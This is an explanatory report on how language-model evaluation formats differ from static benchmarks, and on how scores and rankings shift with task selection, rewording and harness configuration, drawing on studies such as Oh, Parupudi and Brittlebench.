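# Pairwise, sequential and adversarial evaluation of language models compared with static benchmarks

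## What is a static benchmark, and how do the other three formats differ from it?

A language model is a program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and then produces new text; the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. People who build, buy or regulate language models usually judge how good they are with a benchmark, which is a set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A static benchmark gives every model the same fixed questions and marks the answers by the same fixed rule. A well-known example, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

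*The Vulnerability of Language Model Benchmarks* (Banerjee, Agarwal and Singh, 2024), a review from a company laboratory, traces static benchmarks to the 1950s and 1960s and to precision and recall, two measures of how relevant retrieved information is. It then follows them through the automatic machine translation scores of the early 2000s to GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, and MMLU in 2021. Static benchmarks have lasted partly for practical reasons. Tests with an answer key are cheap and anyone can repeat them, as *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges while proposing an alternative. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but adds that they cannot meet every evaluation purpose.

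Evaluators can also compare two models' answers and judge which is better, test a model over a sequence in which earlier results affect later ones, or search for inputs that make a model fail.

### From one question to a leaderboard

A multiple-choice benchmark might include the question "Which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere?", with the options (A) oxygen, (B) carbon dioxide, (C) nitrogen and (D) argon. The question and its options are one item. The scoring rule gives one point for C and nothing for any other answer. An evaluator might give a model a thousand such items, add up the points and divide by a thousand to get the aggregate score, perhaps 83%. A leaderboard ranks several models by their aggregate scores on the same items.

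*SSP-Bench* (2026), a paper on safety and privacy tests, sets out the same chain in symbols. For a model m and items x₁ to x_N, let Eval(m, x) be 1 if the answer to x is acceptable and 0 if it is not. Then

score(m) = [Eval(m, x₁) + … + Eval(m, x_N)] / N

and the ranking is the order of the scores. Every item has the same weight in this sum. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, point out that this is already an assumption, since the average treats all questions as equally informative about the model.

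The same benchmark score can also estimate two different quantities, which NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* calls benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on exactly the items in the test, and generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. The margin of error is larger for generalised accuracy because the test contains only a selection of those questions. A difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant for the test items but not for the wider population.

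Besides having the questions and answer key, whoever runs a benchmark must decide what instructions to put before each question, whether to label the options with letters or digits, what order to list them in, and how to read the model's reply. The harness is the software, including its settings, that carries out these decisions. According to Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the harness supplies the instructions, runs the tasks, records the steps, marks the output and adds up the results.

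A harness can determine a model's answer in more than one way. In one common method, the model writes a reply and the harness looks for the chosen letter in it. In another, the model writes nothing, and the harness compares the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each option, adjusts for length and counts the most probable option as the answer. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, finds both methods in ordinary use and notes that papers often omit which one was used. The choice can affect the score. On the gas question, a model that replies "mostly nitrogen" is right but gets no point from a harness that accepts only a bare letter.

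### What exactly is fragile?

In this report, a result is fragile if a small change in conditions changes it a lot. Writers on evaluation use "fragile", "brittle" and "sensitive" to describe different kinds of result, so it helps to specify each time whether the term refers to a model's behaviour, its score or a ranking.

A model's behaviour is fragile when its answers change even though the substance of the question stays the same. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give the example of "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan", two wordings of a customer's request that a system must handle consistently if the public is to trust it. *Static Benchmarks Are Broken*, which argues for generating new questions for every test, describes sharp drops in performance on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when someone reorders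 the options, rewords the question or adds distracting material. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish this fragility from inconsistency, where a system succeeds at a task on one run and fails on the next under identical conditions. The distinction is useful, although a rerun can also count as the smallest possible change of conditions.

An aggregate score is fragile when it changes a lot under a different but equally reasonable set-up. Parupudi had 12 models answer the same 3,679 multiple-choice items under 26 configurations of the evaluation harness, all based on choices that evaluators make in practice. One model, gemma4-31b, scored from 31% to 89%. Only the configuration changed, so any one of those scores depends heavily on the harness.

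The order of a ranking can change with the configuration. Four of Parupudi's 12 models came first under at least one configuration, but two of them took 24 of the 26 first places. The other two won once each, one by a single item and the other by three. Rankings change most easily among close competitors. *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) uses the term "fragility rate" for the share of model pairs whose comparison fails at least one statistical test. This rate fell as the analysis widened from the top 10 models (45 pairs) to the top 60 (1,770 pairs).

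Instability in a benchmark's scores, its ranking of models or a model's answers to individual items does not imply instability in the other two. If a stricter harness lowers every model's score by ten points, the ranking stays the same. If two models' scores differ by a fraction of a point, their order can flip while both scores barely change. A model can also change its answers to dozens of items between runs and keep the same average, because the gains and losses cancel.

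### Alone or against another, separate or dependent, sampled or searched

On an ordinary static benchmark, evaluators score each answer by itself, no item affects any other, and the benchmark's makers fix the items in advance as a sample of some subject. In pairwise evaluation, evaluators score an answer against another answer. In sequential evaluation, items depend on earlier ones, and in adversarial evaluation, evaluators search for inputs that cause failure. These three differences are independent of one another. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats the evaluator's task, the number of steps and turns, and the source of the inputs as separate elements of a test's design.

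Pairwise comparison differs from a static benchmark in its scoring. On Arena, a public website (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models reply, and the visitor votes for the better reply or declares a tie. Chiang and colleagues, who built the site, asked for votes because getting many people to apply one marking scale is much harder than getting them to say which of two answers they prefer. A statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, then estimates each model's strength from the votes. An evaluator can also make pairwise comparisons without live visitors, by taking two models' answers to an existing static benchmark and comparing them item by item.

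Sequential evaluation is the name for any test in which earlier results affect what comes later, and it covers three rather different arrangements:

- In a **multi-step test**, one model carries a conversation or task through several dependent steps. If it enters the wrong date early in a flight booking, everything after that goes wrong too. Anthropic's guide warns that mistakes can propagate and compound in this way.
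- In an **adaptive test**, the evaluator uses the answers so far to choose the next item or to decide when to stop. Jo and Wilson take the idea from educational testing, where the American college entrance exam, the SAT, works on the same principle.
- In a **tournament**, the results of earlier matches between models decide which models meet next.

The term "sequential" covers two kinds of evaluation. In a multi-step test, the model itself works through a sequence of steps, whereas in an adaptive test or a tournament, the evaluator chooses questions or matches in sequence, largely because well-chosen ones can give a stable result from fewer of them. Evidence that models break down over long tasks is therefore not evidence for adaptive testing.

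Adversarial evaluation differs from a static benchmark in using inputs chosen to make the model fail. Banerjee and colleagues describe an early case in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang added misleading sentences to the passages of a reading test and sharply lowered the scores of leading systems. In red teaming, people or programs act as attackers. Carro and colleagues note that they often work by trial and error, trying an input, looking at the reply and trying again. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or targets for which the test produced the intended failure. This rate does not estimate how often ordinary users will meet a failure, because the attacker chose the inputs to cause one. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries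 and the European Union, suggests mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk.

Because the three questions are independent, one test can combine several formats. Arena is pairwise, its conversations can run to more than one turn, and its operators have used earlier votes to choose which models to pair, so that more votes go to pairs whose order is still uncertain. Anthropic stress-tests its models with long hostile conversations in which a second model plays the user, so the test is both multi-step and adversarial. Whether the questions stay fixed over time is a separate issue. Chiang and colleagues class AlpacaEval as a static benchmark, although its scores come from approximated human preference rather than an answer key.

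### Two invented models with the same average

An example with invented numbers shows how much the format matters. A test has 100 items. Model A gets each item right with probability 0.8, independently on each attempt. Model B always gets the same 80 items right and always fails the other 20.

Models A and B both average 80%, but A's score varies by about four points from run to run and B's does not. A leaderboard based on a single run does not show this difference.

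Comparing the two models item by item does not help. A wins an item when A is right and B is wrong, which happens on 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of comparisons. B wins equally often. They tie on the remaining 68%, where both are right (64%) or both are wrong (4%).

Now suppose that a task consists of ten items in a row, drawn at random with replacement, and that the model succeeds only if all ten answers are right. Each model has a probability of 0.8 of getting a randomly drawn item right, so each completes the task with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%. (If no item may come up twice, B's figure drops to 9.5% and A's stays put, a gap that few evaluators would notice.)

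If each model attempts every item ten times, A gets all ten attempts right on 10.7% of the items and B on 80%. Rabanser and colleagues define a system's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is its success rate on that task. Consistency is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a system that always succeeds or always fails, so A scores 0.36 and B scores 1. Anthropic's guide distinguishes the probability that all k attempts succeed (pass^k) from the probability that at least one does (pass@k). A is the better choice for someone who can check the answers and needs only one correct one, because in ten attempts it is practically certain to get any item right at least once, while B still solves only 80% of the items.

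An evaluator who searches for failures will find the 20 items that B fails and can reproduce each failure at will. The same search will find no item that A always fails but many that it sometimes fails, because over ten attempts A makes at least one mistake on about 89% of the items. So which model looks easier to break depends on whether the evaluator counts only repeatable failures. If ten of the items B can do were replaced with ten more like those it cannot, B's score would fall to 70% while A's stayed at 80%. B's score therefore depends on which items the test makers happened to include, even though B gets the same result on each item every time.

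Each format detects some kinds of fragility and misses others. In this example, the plain average, the pairwise comparison and the run of mixed items all miss that B consistently fails particular items. An evaluator could find this without a new format by running the static benchmark twice and keeping the marks for each item. B would fail the same 20 items both times, while A would fail only about four items on both runs. The example also understates what sequential and pairwise tests can detect. The steps in its ten-item task don't really depend on each other, so a model that tends to build on its own early mistakes would not stand out here, though it might in a true multi-step test. Answers are also marked only right or wrong, so the pairwise comparison can't reflect a reader's preference between two correct answers.

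Real results mix the two patterns. NIST's statisticians tested models on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, and the models averaged roughly 83%. On "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables of data, the models were more consistent when a question was repeated, and their success varied more from one question to the next, which is closer to Model B. On "Formal Fallacies", where the model must decide whether an argument is valid, more of the variation came from different results on the same question, as with Model A.

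## What does an average over tasks hide?

Most well-known benchmarks are collections of smaller tests. An evaluator can average over the 57 subjects of MMLU, for example, by counting every question equally or every subject equally. The first method gives more weight to subjects with more questions. In the MMLU data used in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026), professional law has 1,534 of the 13,232 questions, nearly 12%, while college physics has 91. Under the second method, law and physics each carry less than 2% of the weight. A model that is unusually good at law therefore scores higher under the first method, even though its answers are the same.

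Either average shows only which model is ahead on the mean, but papers often call the leader "state of the art". According to *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (Oh, 2026), readers then assume that the lead is large enough to matter, that the model wins on most tasks, and that the ranking would stay the same if the tasks changed slightly. The paper, which appeared at ICML, a major machine learning conference, tests these assumptions on stored results from public leaderboards.

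### Three checks on the leading model

Suppose that model A has a better average than model B over a set of tasks. A's margin on a task is the amount by which it beats B there, and the margin is negative where B does better. Oh calculates three quantities from these margins:

- The effect size is the average margin divided by the standard deviation of the margins, which measures how much they vary from task to task. A fails this check at 0.2 or less.
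- The win rate is the share of tasks on which A beats B. A fails at 0.6 or less.
- The breakdown point is the smallest share of tasks whose removal cancels or reverses A's lead. A fails at 0.2 or less.

A pair counts towards the fragility rate if the leader fails at least one check.

For example, suppose A leads B by 10 points on one task and trails by 2 points on each of four others. A's mean lead is 0.4 points and the margins have a standard deviation of about 5.4, which gives an effect size of 0.07. A wins one task in five. Removing that task puts B ahead by 2 points, so the breakdown point is also one in five. This is at the threshold, which counts as a failure. A therefore fails all three checks despite its higher average.

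A may still be the right choice for someone who mainly does the first task. Oh accepts that average scores help people find good models, and objects only to claims of general superiority based on those scores alone.

### Results on ten leaderboards

For each leaderboard, Oh compared every pair among the 20 models with the best averages (14 for time series), using results available at the end of 2025. The last four columns give the percentage of pairs that failed.

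| Leaderboard | What it tests | Tasks | Effect size | Win rate | Breakdown point | Any check (fragility rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU | Language models | 57 | 23 | 34 | 35 | 39 |
| LiveBench | Language models | 21 | 22 | 39 | 36 | 44 |
| Open ASR | Speech recognition | 8 | 30 | 35 | 32 | 46 |
| Open VLM | Models for images and text | 29 | 26 | 21 | 41 | 42 |
| VBench | Video generation | 16 | 22 | 34 | 47 | 54 |
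| TabArena, binary | Data tables | 30 | 28 | 38 | 59 | 61 |
| TabArena, multiclass | Data tables | 8 | 44 | 42 | 52 | 59 |
| TabArena, regression | Data tables | 13 | 3 | 47 | 55 | 58 |
| TSFM-Bench, absolute error | Time series | 72 | 29 | 46 | 57 | 62 |
| TSFM-Bench, squared error | Time series | 72 | 55 | 60 | 75 | 75 |

The paper's headline result is that more than half of the comparisons fail, 891 of 1,702 pairs (52%) across all the rows. But the ten rows come from only seven leaderboards, with TabArena appearing three times and TSFM-Bench twice, and the tabular and time-series rows push the total over half. On the two leaderboards for language models, 159 of 380 pairs (42%) fail, which is still a lot of leads that depend on a few tasks or a small margin.

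The two TSFM-Bench rows use the same models and tasks and differ only in how they measure error. Squaring errors gives very large ones more weight, so a single unusual dataset can determine the average.

The TabArena rows need more caution. They do not describe TabArena's published ranking, which uses Elo, a rating calculated from wins and losses, whereas Oh averages the models' errors. The regression row also shows that, with fewer than 25 tasks, the effect-size check cannot catch a lead that comes from a single task. If a model leads on one of k tasks and ties on the rest, its effect size is exactly 1/√k. For 13 tasks that is 0.28, which passes. The average effect size in the regression row was also 0.28, with very little variation between pairs, so one dataset with large errors probably decided most of those comparisons.

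### Do the checks exaggerate the problem?

All three thresholds are conventions. The psychologist Jacob Cohen labelled an effect size of 0.2 "small", and statisticians who study robustness treat a breakdown point below 0.2 as fragile. The win-rate threshold of 0.6 is more lenient than the 0.75 that some earlier researchers recommended.

Oh claims that when the thresholds are relaxed one at a time, the fragility rate for MMLU stays above 30%, and also that the rates for all ten benchmarks stay above 50%. The second claim is wrong, since four of the ten rates the paper reports are below 50% even at the original thresholds. In an appendix, Oh lowers the win-rate threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 and reports rates from 35% to 75%, with five of the ten below 50%. The rate for MMLU falls only from 39% to 35%, which is consistent with the first claim. Lowering the threshold changes nothing for the two leaderboards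 with eight tasks, because a model needs five wins out of eight to pass either threshold. The paper gives no figures for relaxing all three thresholds together.

Counting a failure on any of three checks does little to inflate the results, despite the objection that almost any leader will fail at least one. On MMLU, 39% of pairs fail at least one check, only four points above the rate for the breakdown point alone. If failures were independent, the rate would be about 67%. Across the ten rows, counting any failure adds between 0 and 11 points to the failure rate on the most demanding single check. Mostly the same pairs fail the three checks, which weakens Oh's argument that the checks capture distinct failure modes.

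The breakdown point is the harshest check in eight of the ten rows, partly because Oh removes the leader's best tasks first. On MMLU, a leader fails if its lead disappears without its 11 most favourable subjects, although removing 11 at random would shrink the lead far less. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) proposes a measure that doesn't assume this worst case, the probability that a model would take a given rank on a fresh random draw of the same number of tasks. Evaluators can estimate it by repeatedly resampling the tasks they already have. This probability is more useful for someone who wants to know whether a ranking would hold up on another similar test.

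### Close models and lucky wins

The fragility rate on MMLU is 53% among the top 10 models, 39% among the top 20 and 20% among the top 60. Oh points out that state-of-the-art claims concentrate at the top, where the evidence for them is weakest. This is largely to be expected when the models compared are nearly equal in quality. The first two models on HELM MMLU are 0.07 percentage points apart, while a pool of 60 includes many pairs that are easy to tell apart.

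A model can also win a subject by luck. If two models each have an 85% chance of answering any question correctly, and their errors are independent, their scores on a 100-question subject will typically differ by about five points. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) compared 15 models on each MMLU subject, averaging over 100 variations of the prompt. In high school macroeconomics, the models fell into several distinct groups. In abstract algebra, the paper could not separate any of the 15, so a win there is almost no evidence that one model is better. Oh's win rate counts both subjects equally and does not account for this uncertainty.

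A failed check can therefore mean that two models have different strengths or that they are about equally good. Oh acknowledges that the checks cannot show which is the case.

A failed check also doesn't show that either model is brittle, because Oh reanalysed existing scores and did not test the models on new or reworded questions (the next section deals with rewording). Two models could each give the same answers every time and still swap ranks when an evaluator drops a few subjects.

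### Would more tasks help?

Oh concludes that adding more tasks of a similar kind does not make a ranking more stable. When Oh applied the checks to samples of the MMLU subjects, the fragility rate was 30% with 7 subjects, 41% with 27 and 39% with all 57.

The comparison is less clear than it looks, because a model that leads only by luck passes the checks more easily when there are few subjects. Suppose two models are equally good and their margins vary from subject to subject only by chance, following a normal distribution. Whichever is ahead will pass the effect-size check about 62% of the time with 7 subjects, but about 14% of the time with 57. This difference could hide a real gain in stability as the number of subjects grows.

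Better evidence comes from Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, who studied agents, meaning models that use software tools to carry out tasks. An agent needs a scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools, and some models work better with some scaffolds than with others. The authors measure the reliability of a ranking on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of the variation in relative scores that reflects lasting differences between models. For one benchmark with n tasks and s scaffolds,

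reliability = M / (M + T/n + S/s + E/(n × s))

Here M is the variance between models, T the variance from models suiting particular tasks, S the variance from models suiting particular scaffolds, and E the remaining variance. Adding tasks increases n, which shrinks T/n and E/(n × s) towards zero but leaves S/s unchanged. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings studied by an estimated 0.097 at most.

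Hardy and colleagues projected a larger gain from variety. For an evaluator who wants to rank models across many kinds of agent work, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. These projections come from a statistical model and concern agents, so the numbers may not carry over to question-and-answer tests. They support Oh's doubts about adding more of the same, but suggest that a broader benchmark can still be better.

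### How different are the models' strengths?

An average hides little if models that are good at one subject are equally good at the rest, and to a large extent they are. Xie and colleagues measured the correlation in accuracy between pairs of MMLU subjects across 4,272 models. The median was 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match, although the lowest was 0.49. About 98% of these models are community-made variants, most of them built from a small number of original models, and they range from weak to strong. In such a group, the average is a good guide to which models are generally capable, but a much poorer guide to which of two similar models is better at a particular subject.

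*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2026) addresses this second question with BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks containing 839,000 items. A language model labelled each item by subject, the skill it requires and whether it concerns a particular culture. The researchers ran 15 openly available models on about 33,000 of the English items. Of the 105 pairs of models, 31 (29.5%) changed order between science questions and questions on art and sports.

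The researchers also selected pairs of models whose overall accuracy differed by at most five percentage points. The median overall difference in these pairs was 1.2 points, but the median of their average per-subject differences was 4.7 points. Some increase is inevitable, because differences in opposite directions cancel in the overall score but not in the per-subject average. The subject labels were also only 87% accurate. Even so, the choice of questions affected a practical decision, because the two models that led on a general mix of subjects swapped places on a test the researchers assembled for a legal chatbot.

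Models can change order between two tasks for reasons other than a difference in knowledge. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a study of ten models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, found the clearest reversals between tasks with similar content but different evaluation conventions. As with MMLU, one general factor accounted for much of the pattern in the scores, but some pairs of models still changed places. Uneven strengths also affect the results of Swiss-system tournaments, described in a later section.

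Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a measure called Harmony for how evenly a model's performance is spread over a benchmark. They first sort the items into k groups, or subdomains, according to how similarly the model responds to them. Each group i has a share of the items wᵢ and an accuracy aᵢ, and μ is the overall accuracy. The calculation then has three steps:

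1. Give each group a closeness score Kᵢ = exp(−((aᵢ − μ)/b)²), which is 1 when the group's accuracy equals the overall accuracy and falls towards 0 as the two move apart. The number b sets how quickly it falls.
2. Multiply each Kᵢ by wᵢ and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Call these shares pᵢ.
3. Calculate Harmony = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ) / log k.

Harmony is 1 when all the shares are equal and approaches 0 when one group has nearly everything. The paper calculates it for 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. Questions on biological concepts dominate ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, so a model strong in biology can score well there despite weaknesses in physics or geography. Removing very similar items from the benchmarks changed accuracy significantly where Harmony was low but left it about the same where Harmony was high. However, the benchmarks with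 low Harmony lost more items, and larger cuts would tend to produce larger changes anyway.

Harmony fell with model size in the Qwen and Llama families and rose in Gemma and OLMo, so larger models were not consistently more even. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also followed two OLMo models through training. Harmony dipped and then rose steadily while average accuracy barely improved, so the average alone would not have shown the change.

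The formula has two drawbacks as a measure of evenness. First, it depends on the sizes of the groups as well as the model's accuracy on them. If four groups hold 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the items, a model that is equally accurate on all four gets a Harmony of only 0.68. Second, it largely ignores how big the differences in accuracy are, because b is proportional to the typical spread between groups, apart from a small minimum. A model that scores 50%, 70% and 90% on three groups of equal size has a Harmony of 0.98, and so does one that scores 65%, 70% and 75%. Anyone choosing between those two models would learn more from each model's three accuracies.

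## How far do scores depend on wording, set-up and flaws in the test?

Oh's checks removed tasks from a benchmark without changing the remaining questions. Scores can also change if an evaluator keeps every task but rewords the questions or changes the harness. Even without such changes, a score can be misleading if the answer key contains mistakes or the model saw the answers during training.

### Rewording the questions

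In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of almost 53,000 multiple-choice questions. The questions came from six benchmarks, including MMLU and several science tests. The researchers kept the answer options and their order the same. They gave 34 models all six versions of each question, then simulated 1,000 reworded tests per benchmark by picking one version of each question at random.

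On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored higher on the original questions than on the paraphrased ones, five scored about the same and one scored lower. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern. The paper gives no overall figure for the fall in scores. Mean accuracy across the models was 54% on both the first and the last paraphrases. On the original questions, it was 59% if the six benchmarks count equally, but 55% if every question counts equally. The average fall could therefore be from less than one percentage point to about five.

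The models' ranking barely changed. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, was above 0.9 on every benchmark, so at most about one pair of models in 20 changed order. But a high tau is easy to reach with this pool, because most pairs of models scored too far apart to change places. On the original questions, the best model averaged 87% and the six weakest about 24%, which is what guessing would give.

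The models' answers were less stable than their ranking. Across all six versions, a model on average gave more than one answer to between 15% and 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Among models with more than 15 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), the more accurate ones were also more consistent. Among smaller models, the more accurate ones were less consistent, because some of the weakest gave the same wrong answer whatever the wording.

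These results depend on the paraphrases preserving the questions' meaning. Lunardi and colleagues argue that they do, partly because the number of distinct answers from models rose with each added paraphrase. But that number can never fall as paraphrases are added, and it would also rise if a paraphrase changed a question's meaning. The researchers say they still need to check the paraphrases by hand.

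### Separating sensitivity from difficulty

A model can get a question wrong because the question is hard or because of its particular wording. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) propose a way to separate these two causes. They altered the questions of eight benchmarks with typos, stray punctuation, added context and paraphrases, and counted an alteration as harmless if it left the correct answer unchanged and removed no necessary information. A model judge rated 99.8% of the sampled cases as keeping all the crucial information, and human experts checked the riskiest alterations.

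For one model on one benchmark, let pᵢ be the share of the versions of item i that the model answers correctly. The calculation is then

V(item) = the variance of pᵢ across items

V(prompt) = the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

brittleness = V(prompt) / [V(item) + V(prompt)]

An item adds nothing to V(prompt) if the model always gets it right or always gets it wrong, and adds the most if the model gets it right in half the versions. Model B, one of the two invented models in the first section, always fails the same 20 items, so its brittleness is 0. Model A, which has an 80% chance of being right on every attempt, would have a brittleness close to 1.

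Model A also shows that brittleness can be high even when wording has no effect, because its answers vary by chance. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so they could not separate chance from wording, and they describe V(prompt) as an upper bound on the effect of wording. Because brittleness is a share, it is also a poor guide to how many points a model loses. A model that answers each item correctly in 98% of that item's versions would also have a brittleness near 1.

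Brittleness was about one half for most of the six open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and above a quarter for the two commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. When the researchers calculated it for each benchmark, it was more than half on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They suggest that many models now have similar knowledge of the material, so the models differ mainly in their sensitivity to wording. Guessing seems at least as likely an explanation on GPQA. Earlier work that Parupudi cites linked sensitivity to option order with items on which a model assigns similar probabilities to its leading choices, and a hard test has many such items.

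The number of points lost varied a lot with the kind of alteration. The table shows the drop from the most damaging alteration of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Alteration | Six open-weight models | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, split words, extra spaces | 7.1 to 9.4 | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the prompt | 5.4 to 21.6 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
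| Added context, such as a persona | 0.8 to 14.8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.0 to 1.2 | 0.4 | 5.7 |

Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest Llama model tested, had the largest fall, which matches the paper's headline figure of about 21%. Paraphrases barely affected the open-weight models, which fits the lower end of the range for the study by Lunardi and colleagues. Romanou and colleagues caution that paraphrases written by a language model may make questions easier by standardising the language. GPT-5 is the exception in the last row, but it ran with minimal reasoning and might do better with more.

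A single alteration changed the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. The study that found a stable ranking of 34 models measured something different, so the two results don't contradict each other. The 63% figure counts any change in the order, even if only one of the 15 pairs of models swapped places, and the researchers didn't measure how often a rerun would change the order. Their rank correlations are more informative. The altered ranking correlated with the original at about 0.9 after word splitting, but only 0.63 to 0.67 after quotation marks or line breaks were added.

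Scores on programming benchmarks can also depend on how the programs are written. In *Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?*, researchers rewrote the programs in a benchmark without changing what they do. All ten models did significantly worse, and some changed places in the ranking.

### Changing the harness

Parupudi uses 26 harness configurations. Twenty-four of them combine six orders of the answer options with four prompt formats. Two formats label the options with letters, one uses digits, and one uses letters and explicitly tells the model to reply with the letter. In the remaining two configurations, the harness compares the probabilities of the options instead of reading a written reply. The reference configuration uses plain letters, the original order and a written reply.

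Gemma4-31b ranked first under the reference set-up but lost first place in 10 of the 26 configurations. The winner usually depended on the labels. Gemma4-31b came first in all 12 configurations that used the two plain letter formats, and qwen3-14b came first in all six that used digits. The winning margins were mostly large, with medians of about 181 items for gemma4-31b and 98 for qwen3-14b. Mixtral-8x7b ranked 11th of 12 under the reference set-up but finished within three items of first place both times under probability scoring.

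Some of this may have little to do with knowledge. Parupudi did not separate wrong answers from replies the harness could not read, so the results don't distinguish a model that knows the answer but ignores the requested format from one that doesn't know it.

Parupudi also asked which items produce the score gaps between models ranked next to each other. An item is stable for a model if the model gets it right under all 26 configurations or wrong under all 26. On the items that were stable for both neighbours, the two models were practically tied. Five of the 11 neighbouring pairs agreed on every such item, four disagreed on one, and in the other two pairs the disagreements cancelled out. The remaining items therefore accounted for nearly all of each gap, 95.7% on average over the ten pairs whose scores differed. Parupudi concludes that the stable items do not support the order of neighbouring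 models.

The split is too strict to show that the order is unreliable. Suppose model A gets an item right under 25 configurations and model B gets it right under five. The item is good evidence that A is better, but it counts as unstable. To count as a stable advantage for A, the item would have to be right 26 times for A and wrong 26 times for B, and B will often get a lucky hit when the options change places. Between 72 and 336 of the 3,679 items were stable for both models in a pair. How often the order reverses across configurations is a better guide, and Parupudi reports that too:

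| Neighbouring pair, higher model first | Gap under the reference, in points | Share of gap from unstable items | Configurations that reverse the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma4-31b, llama3.3-70b | 4.8 | 99% | 8 of 26 |
| gemma4-12b, qwen3-14b | 0.1 | 67% | 21 of 26 |
| qwen3-32b, qwen3-4b | 5.2 | 100% | 1 of 26 |
| llama3.1-8b, mixtral-8x7b | 1.3 | 100% | 19 of 26 |
| mixtral-8x7b, llama3.2-3b | 8.2 | 100% | 0 of 26 |

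In the last pair, the whole gap comes from unstable items, yet no configuration reverses the order. Across the whole ranking, however, a typical configuration put about 29% of the 66 pairs in a different order from the reference, far more than paraphrasing did in the study by Lunardi and colleagues.

The same caution applies to Parupudi's finding about shortened benchmarks. Evaluators who want a cheaper test often keep the items that best separate strong models from weak ones. On average, the 100 items that did this best were unstable for 96% of the models, compared with 85% for the benchmark as a whole. Some link between separation and instability is natural, since an item that strong models answer reliably and weak models guess will both separate them and change with the set-up. But shortening did make the winner less certain. The number of models that came first at least once rose from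 four with the full benchmark to an average of 5.1 with 100 items chosen at random, and to 5.7 with the 100 that best separated the models.

The choice between reading a written reply and comparing probabilities had the largest effect of the three settings. The effects would be smaller without the two configurations that use probability scoring, which some readers may consider unsuitable for chat models. Parupudi tested only multiple-choice questions, on models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and does not claim the numbers apply to leading commercial models.

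For newer models that reason before answering, the prompt seems to matter less on simple tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, tried several prompts and settings on one such model with the 198 hardest GPQA questions. Its scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that could be due to chance in a test this small. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, by up to 15%. Epoch AI also found that some companies hosting open-weight models cut replies short or returned errors. It counted these as failures when comparing hosts, so those scores partly measured the hosting service.

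### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a player must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. On the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model can carry forward only whatever notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its models.

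Astra's best score was 62.7% on the Standard harness, with reasoning effort set to "max", and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter, with reasoning effort set to "high". It scored 98.6% on the adapter at "max" and 54.8% on the Standard harness at "high". Even with reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% on the adapter. Its best adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for its best Standard run.

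Changing the harness differs from replacing letters with digits because a model that keeps its earlier reasoning has more information on the next turn, so the two harnesses in effect test different systems. ARC Prize now publishes both results. It uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms and the Provider Adapter to see how well a model can do with its provider's own tools.

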